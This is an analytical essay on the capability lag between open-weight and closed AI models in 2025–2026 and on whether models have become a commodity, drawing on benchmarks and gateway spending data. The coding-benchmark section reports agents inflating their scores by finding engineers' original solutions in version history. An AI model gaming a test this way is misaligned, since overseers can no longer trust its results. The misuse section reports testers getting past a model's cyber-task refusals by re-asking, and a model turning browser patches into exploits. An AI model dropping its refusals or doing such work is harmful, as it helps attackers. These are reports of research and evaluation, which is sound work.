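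Ihle and his co-authors also found that the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, the reverse of the SemiAnalysis trend. The results conflict partly because the two methods measure R1 differently. On the ladder method, the lag was 4.3 months because R1 reached several of o1-preview's rungs at release. On the SemiAnalysis composite, R1 was still 12 points behind o1-preview and only the May update closed the gap, so the lag was 8.5 months. Later lags of five or six months look like an increase from 4.3 months but a decrease from 8.5.

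The lag may also be longer than it looks because closed laboratories have models they haven't released. Every estimate here measures the lag from a closed model's release, but the laboratory may have had the model for months. Cloutier and colleagues reported that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. For Claude Fable 5 they put the delay at about 114 days, assuming that Anthropic finished training the underlying Mythos model in mid-February. Laboratories never release some models, for safety or commercial reasons. Open-weight developers have delays too, so one cannot simply add these months to the lag.

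A few errors make open models look further behind than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where the models sometimes perform slightly worse. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a private test, which may have raised the closed scores. The newest open-weight models are often missing from an index because nobody has run enough tests on them yet.

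Six to nine months seems a fair guess for the general lag in 2026, with shorter lags on familiar public tests. There is only weak evidence that the lag is shrinking towards zero, as a full catch-up would require.

### The best models in December 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came closest to closing the gap with closed models. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that this put it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all on 53, and only 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot offered the model through its paid interface on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the best open-weight model in the world once the weights were out. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page now offers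 all 2.8 trillion parameters.

The near-tie lasted six weeks at most. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap to the top closed models at about 11 to 12 points. The gap had also widened quickly in the spring. Kimi K2.6 was 3 points behind the closed leaders on 20 April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days later, and Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) showed the gap doubling to 6 points. The gap on any one day depends heavily on who released a model last.

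Scores from different months are also comparable only if they come from the same version of the index, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests. Kimi K3 scored 57 when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it in July, but its score was 44 by October, according to *Aufholjagd* (Schock, 2026). K3.1 Pro's 55 was therefore a large improvement on K3, although it looks like a small decline from 57.

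Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December and published a comparison that includes the other leading open-weight models (Amazon, 2026). DeepSWE is a public test of software engineering. The held-out tasks, which Amazon keeps out of training, come from its own businesses, from retail to chip design. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's held-out tasks |
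|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Amazon Ergo | open | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 69.5 | 5.7 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | open | 59.1 | 3.1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 71.3 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 71.2 | 67.9 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | closed | 69.2 | 6.3 | 55.3 |

On DeepSWE, two open-weight models beat both current closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Opus 5.5 by 7 points there but trails it by 27 on the held-out tasks. Ergo may have an advantage on the held-out tasks because they come from the company that built it, but that would not explain why Kimi does so much worse than Opus. But Kimi and Ergo both beat GPT-5.5, which was only about six months old when Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared. As with GLM-5.2 in June, a wide gap in points may correspond to a fairly short lag in time.

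Kimi had a similar result on another test of judgement in software work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmarks include 60 tasks in which an agent must choose designs for unfamiliar systems and notice when technically correct code should not be shipped. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16.7%, against 31% to 51% for the leading Claude and GPT models. But one closed model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored slightly lower than Kimi, at 16.1%.

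Open-weight models have clearly led on individual tests. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports, for example, that Kimi K3 took first place on a web development leaderboard in July. Overall, open-weight models came closest to leading in 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch's margin of error is wide enough that either model could have been ahead. No open-weight model appears to have held sole first place on Epoch's index or Artificial Analysis's. Still, open-weight models have passed the flagship models of OpenAI and Google, if only briefly, which is far more than they had managed in 2023.

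### Less time to prepare for misuse

Ghodsi welcomes a short lag, but it also gives people who defend computer systems less time to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in summer 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models from early and mid-2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI warned that these results do not predict how quickly open-weight models will match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

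The lag gives defenders some time to use the best closed models before anyone can download something equally capable. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall open weights that people have already copied, and anyone who has them can often train the model to stop refusing requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the tasks in AISI's tests, the testers got past the refusals without retraining it, by asking again a few times.

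The case for openness is partly about safety. Organisations can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own systems and study its internals, and no supplier can withdraw it during an emergency. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a cyberattack that involved a closed OpenAI model. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replied that this was overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

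An experiment Epoch AI published in October supports Papadatos's point about speed. Fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser are public for a while before users receive the update. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can run the same model on the same fixes, but users remain exposed until the update arrives.

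## Whether models have become a commodity, 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 Ghodsi told several interviewers that language models were already a commodity. On the talk show TBPN he compared them to gasoline, saying it makes no difference to the car which station a driver uses, according to TBPN Digest's *Databricks hits $4.8B revenue run rate with 55% growth* (2025). He gave the fullest version of this argument a week later, in BG2Pod's *AI Enterprise* (2025). He said that one model is better this week and another the next, so buyers should "just compare price".

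Ghodsi thought open source was helping to make models a commodity. Linux had reduced the value of Windows because it was similar and free, and he said open-weight models, especially Alibaba's Qwen, were now doing the same to closed models. He also said that American start-ups were distilling Chinese models and selling the results under American brands.

If every company can buy the same general knowledge, none gains an edge from it. Ghodsi therefore expected the value to lie in a company's own data, which competitors cannot buy. He said in Fortune's *How Databricks could achieve a trillion dollar valuation* (2025) that AI that understands such data is "very elusive". He expected most of the value to go to applications, though he admitted, "I just don't know which apps." One of his examples was the Royal Bank of Canada, whose agents write a research report within 15 minutes of a company's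 earnings call, compared with an industry standard of two hours. He added that other banks would copy it. Applications can therefore become commodities too, unless they depend on data that nobody else has.

The gasoline comparison is weaker than it sounds, because drivers can ignore the brand when the fuel is the same, but models differ if one is better this week and another the next. Ghodsi partly conceded this when he said buyers might choose the cheaper commodity or join a "flight to smarter commodity". It would be fairer to say that models come in grades. Competition pushes the price towards cost in any grade that several suppliers offer, while a laboratory alone in the top grade can charge more until others reach it. Open-weight models are six to nine months behind, which may be long enough for that laboratory to earn a lot of money.

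Ghodsi also said that makers of commodities could be very valuable companies, and gave the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as an example. TSMC is an odd example, because customers who need the most advanced chips have almost no other supplier, which is why its margins are high.

### Selling every model

In 2025 Databricks made deals with suppliers of closed models while Llama, the open-weight family it had backed, fell behind. It agreed to sell Anthropic's models, and on 25 September Databricks (2025) announced a $100 million partnership with OpenAI that gave its more than 20,000 customers direct access to OpenAI's models, with GPT-5 as a "flagship model". OpenAI was also one of Databricks' largest customers, according to Inbox.lv's *The CEO who believes AGI is already here*.

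These deals are consistent with the commodity claim but are poor evidence for it. A company might offer models from every supplier because it considers them interchangeable and wants the suppliers to compete, or because its customers insist on particular models. Databricks advertised GPT-5's "state-of-the-art performance", which would be a strange selling point if customers could not tell models apart. The deals fit less well with Databricks' statement at the 2024 launch of DBRX that companies would no longer need to rely on a handful of closed models.

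### Open models for routine work

Ghodsi told Bloomberg on 5 June 2026 that a leading model now loses its dominance within about a month, according to *Databricks CEO on Unifying Data & AI Agents* (2026). He also talked more about cost that year. In the same interview, he supported his remark that open models were "absolutely dominating" by asking whether a company would rather pay $30 million or $1 million if the cheaper option meant using a Chinese model, according to CEOInterviews' transcript.

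Eleven days later, at Databricks' annual conference, he said large companies were paying for top models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos for the most demanding tasks and using simple open models for chores, according to 智东西's *千亿美元估值AI独角兽营收创新高！ARR暴涨80%，AI产品年入115亿* (2026). He said they had moved from "tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible, to "valuemaxxing", or getting the most out of each token.

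In July he gave CNBC the same advice and called the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 a game changer, 钛媒体 reported. Demand for Kimi and GLM had risen sharply on Databricks, but so had demand for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Ghodsi recommends using open models for routine work and closed models for tasks that need them, which is a much more modest position than predicting that open models will replace closed ones. Under this division of labour, the closed laboratories lose the routine work but keep their customers and the best-paid work. Their sales can still rise if customers' total use of AI grows fast enough. The advice works only if buyers can tell which tasks need the better model, which is hard to reconcile with his remark in December that they "can't even really tell the difference".

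### Databricks' coding benchmark

In July 2026 Databricks published *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase*, a test of how much of the company's programming work an open-weight model could take over. Gaba, Mathur and colleagues built the tasks from changes that the company's engineers had already merged into its code, choosing recent, self-contained ones that people had written and that came with good tests. They described the goal of each change to an agent without revealing the solution, and set the tests aside until the agent reported that it had finished. Then they ran the tests on its work.

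Some early scores looked implausibly high. Agents could find the engineers' original solutions in the code's version history, so the team blocked access to that history.

Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 was statistically tied with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on quality and cost $1.28 per task, against $1.94 for Opus. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 81% of the tasks, compared with 87% for Opus, and cost more, at $2.09 per task. Opus's price per token was about 1.7 times Sonnet's, but Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens.

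GLM's saving of about a third per task is much smaller than its token prices suggest. Z.ai charged $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. That is roughly a fifth of Opus 4.8's price, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

Even the remaining third may not come entirely from the model. Gaba and colleagues found that the harness, the program that feeds code to a model and carries out its commands, could more than double the cost of a task without changing the quality. A Hacker News reader noted that in the chart, GLM 5.2 matched Opus while running in a simple harness called Pi, whereas Opus ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. If the published costs come from those two runs, Opus might have been just as cheap in Pi. Opus also had the best score on the chart, 90%.

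The benchmark is still good evidence that an open-weight model can do everyday coding at a large software company. The tasks came from private code, so it is unlikely that any model had seen the answers in training. But they were well defined and had clear tests, so they show less about open-ended design work. Gaba and colleagues concluded that engineers were using the most expensive models by default when much of their work did not require them. They decided to shift more of that work to models in the class of Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 Mini, which are closed, so closed laboratories can also compete for routine work by selling smaller models.

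### Switching between suppliers

People switch models "in one day", Ghodsi told BG2Pod, whereas the choice between Google Sheets and Excel was still a "religious battle" inside Databricks.

Some of the best evidence on switching comes from AI gateways, services through which companies send requests to many models. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs one. DeepSeek had under 1% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026, but by July only Anthropic had more, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. Much of DeepSeek's gain came from Google, whose share of the tokens used by personal assistants fell by more than half in a month while DeepSeek's more than tripled. Customers who used open-weight models showed "no loyalty to specific labs", according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*.

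The Databricks AI Index of November 2026 uses gateway traffic from thousands of companies to track the share that use several providers. It overstates how many use several at once, because Databricks counts every provider a company has used since 20 July. A company that tried Gemini once in August and has used only Claude since counts as using two.

A company can also use several models without treating them as interchangeable. Vercel's heaviest users, with more than 10 million requests a month, regularly used an average of 35 models, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Those with under a thousand requests used one. A company that runs 35 models has probably chosen different ones for different jobs. If models were interchangeable, like gasoline, it would need only the cheapest.

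Anthropic's customers were less quick to switch than Google's. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and withdrew it within days because of US export controls. The company still received 61% of spending on Vercel's gateway that month, down from 65% in May but about the same as in April. This is only a weak test of loyalty, since few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 so quickly.

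### Price

In a commodity market, competition should push the average price down. On Vercel's gateway, the average price per token rose by almost 20% in May 2026 and was flat in June, even though customers were using far more of the cheap open-weight models. The average for closed frontier models rose by about 12% in June. These averages depend on what customers buy, so they can rise without any laboratory raising its prices. Even so, customers who could easily have switched to a cheaper model were paying more per token for closed models.

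Ghodsi's argument is stronger when applied to the price of a fixed level of capability. By mid-2026, GLM 5.2 matched the quality of Opus 4.8's coding work, at least on Databricks' tasks, for about a fifth of the price per token. Any company with enough processors can host GLM 5.2, so no host can charge much more than the computing costs for long. Older capabilities therefore behave like a commodity, although the newest ones have not.

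### Tokens and spending

Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 11% in April to 29% in June and 36% in July. Constellation Research reported a record of 62% on 22 August. Databricks' index also tracks the open-weight share of tokens, but it covers only models that Databricks hosts and leaves out requests that customers send through Databricks' gateway to outside suppliers. Those requests probably go mostly to closed models, in which case the open-weight share of all the gateway's traffic is lower than the index shows.

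A 30% share of tokens can be a very small share of the money. Suppose customers use 100 million tokens, of which 30 million go to open-weight models at $1 per million and 70 million to closed models at $10 per million. They spend $30 on the open-weight models and $700 on the closed ones, so open-weight models collect $30 out of $730, or about 4%. In general, if open-weight models have a share *t* of the tokens and their price is *r* times the closed price:

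share of spending = (t × r) ÷ (t × r + 1 − t)

If open-weight tokens cost half as much as closed ones rather than a tenth as much, the same 30% of tokens would account for about 18% of spending.

The real figures look much like the example:

| Source and period | Open-weight share of use | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, 2025 | about 20% | about 4% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | just under 4% |
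| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | nearly 9% |

Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue measured the second column as a share of revenue, while Vercel calculates spending from published list prices.

The jump in July matters more than the growth in tokens. Putting Vercel's figures into the formula gives an *r* of about 0.10 for June and 0.17 for July, so the average open-weight token went from a tenth of the closed price to about a sixth. Either customers were moving to more expensive open-weight models, which suggests they trusted these models with harder work, or they were paying less for closed ones. Either explanation would support Ghodsi's argument, although one month of data is weak evidence.

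Open-weight models' low share of spending can also understate how much revenue closed laboratories lose to them. When a customer moves $10 of work to an open-weight model that does it for $1, the closed laboratory loses $10 while the open-weight model's host gains only $1. If this were happening on a large enough scale, total spending would stagnate or fall, but spending on Vercel's gateway grew by 27% in June, and the four leading US laboratories took 95% of it.

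Vercel's figures also imply that customers paid Anthropic roughly 14 times as much per token as they paid for open-weight models. Anthropic received at least 72% of spending on coding agents, back-office agents and application development, where mistakes have serious consequences. This is the strongest evidence against the gasoline comparison, because these customers could choose freely and still paid far more for one supplier's models.

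No gateway represents the whole market. OpenAI had 16% of spending on Vercel's gateway in June, but about 56% of large companies' spending on models in an earlier a16z survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*. On OpenRouter, a gateway for developers, Chinese open models had more than 60% of traffic by May, according to PixelMind AI's *Chinese Models Now Run 60% of OpenRouter Traffic*. Keenable's *There is no single open-vs-proprietary share* found that published figures for the open-weight share range from 11% to 79% because they measure different things. Gateways probably overstate both switching and the use of open-weight models, since companies often sign up to them to switch models.

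### Profit

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. This loss does not prove that models have become a commodity, because a laboratory can earn a good margin on every token and still lose money if research and training its next model cost more than those margins bring in. Anthropic's high prices do not prove that its margins are high either, because part of what customers pay covers the cost of running larger models.

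Investors do not appear to expect Anthropic's profits to stay thin. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and by the end of the day the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That price reflects expectations of future profits, which could be wrong. Ghodsi had told BG2Pod that he expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to be "up" in a year, which is hard to reconcile with the gasoline comparison but fits his remark about TSMC.

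A weaker version of his argument fits these facts better. If last year's best model soon becomes cheap, a laboratory has to keep paying for new ones to protect its margin, and that could use up most of its revenue. Selling frontier models might then be a poor business even though they never became a commodity.

Databricks' margins are shrinking too, although it is in the part of the market where Ghodsi expects the value to end up. It charges for use, so extra queries from customers' agents helped raise its annualised revenue to $6.9 billion by June 2026, according to a reposted CNBC report, *Databricks sales growth tops 80%, but margin are shrinking*. But it must also pay for the computing behind those queries. Ghodsi would not say how low its gross margin (the share of sales left after the direct costs of providing the service) would go.

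Databricks does not have to pay a laboratory to use open-weight models, but it must supply the processors itself. 钛媒体 described buying more processors as a central purpose of Databricks's July funding round. Cheap models have therefore not yet raised Databricks's margins, and some of the money customers spend there goes to the companies that supply computing power. Databricks has responded with tools that warn customers when they approach their AI budgets, and with applications for security and marketing, 智东西 reported. In its view, general platforms leave little room for profit, while specialised products can command a premium.
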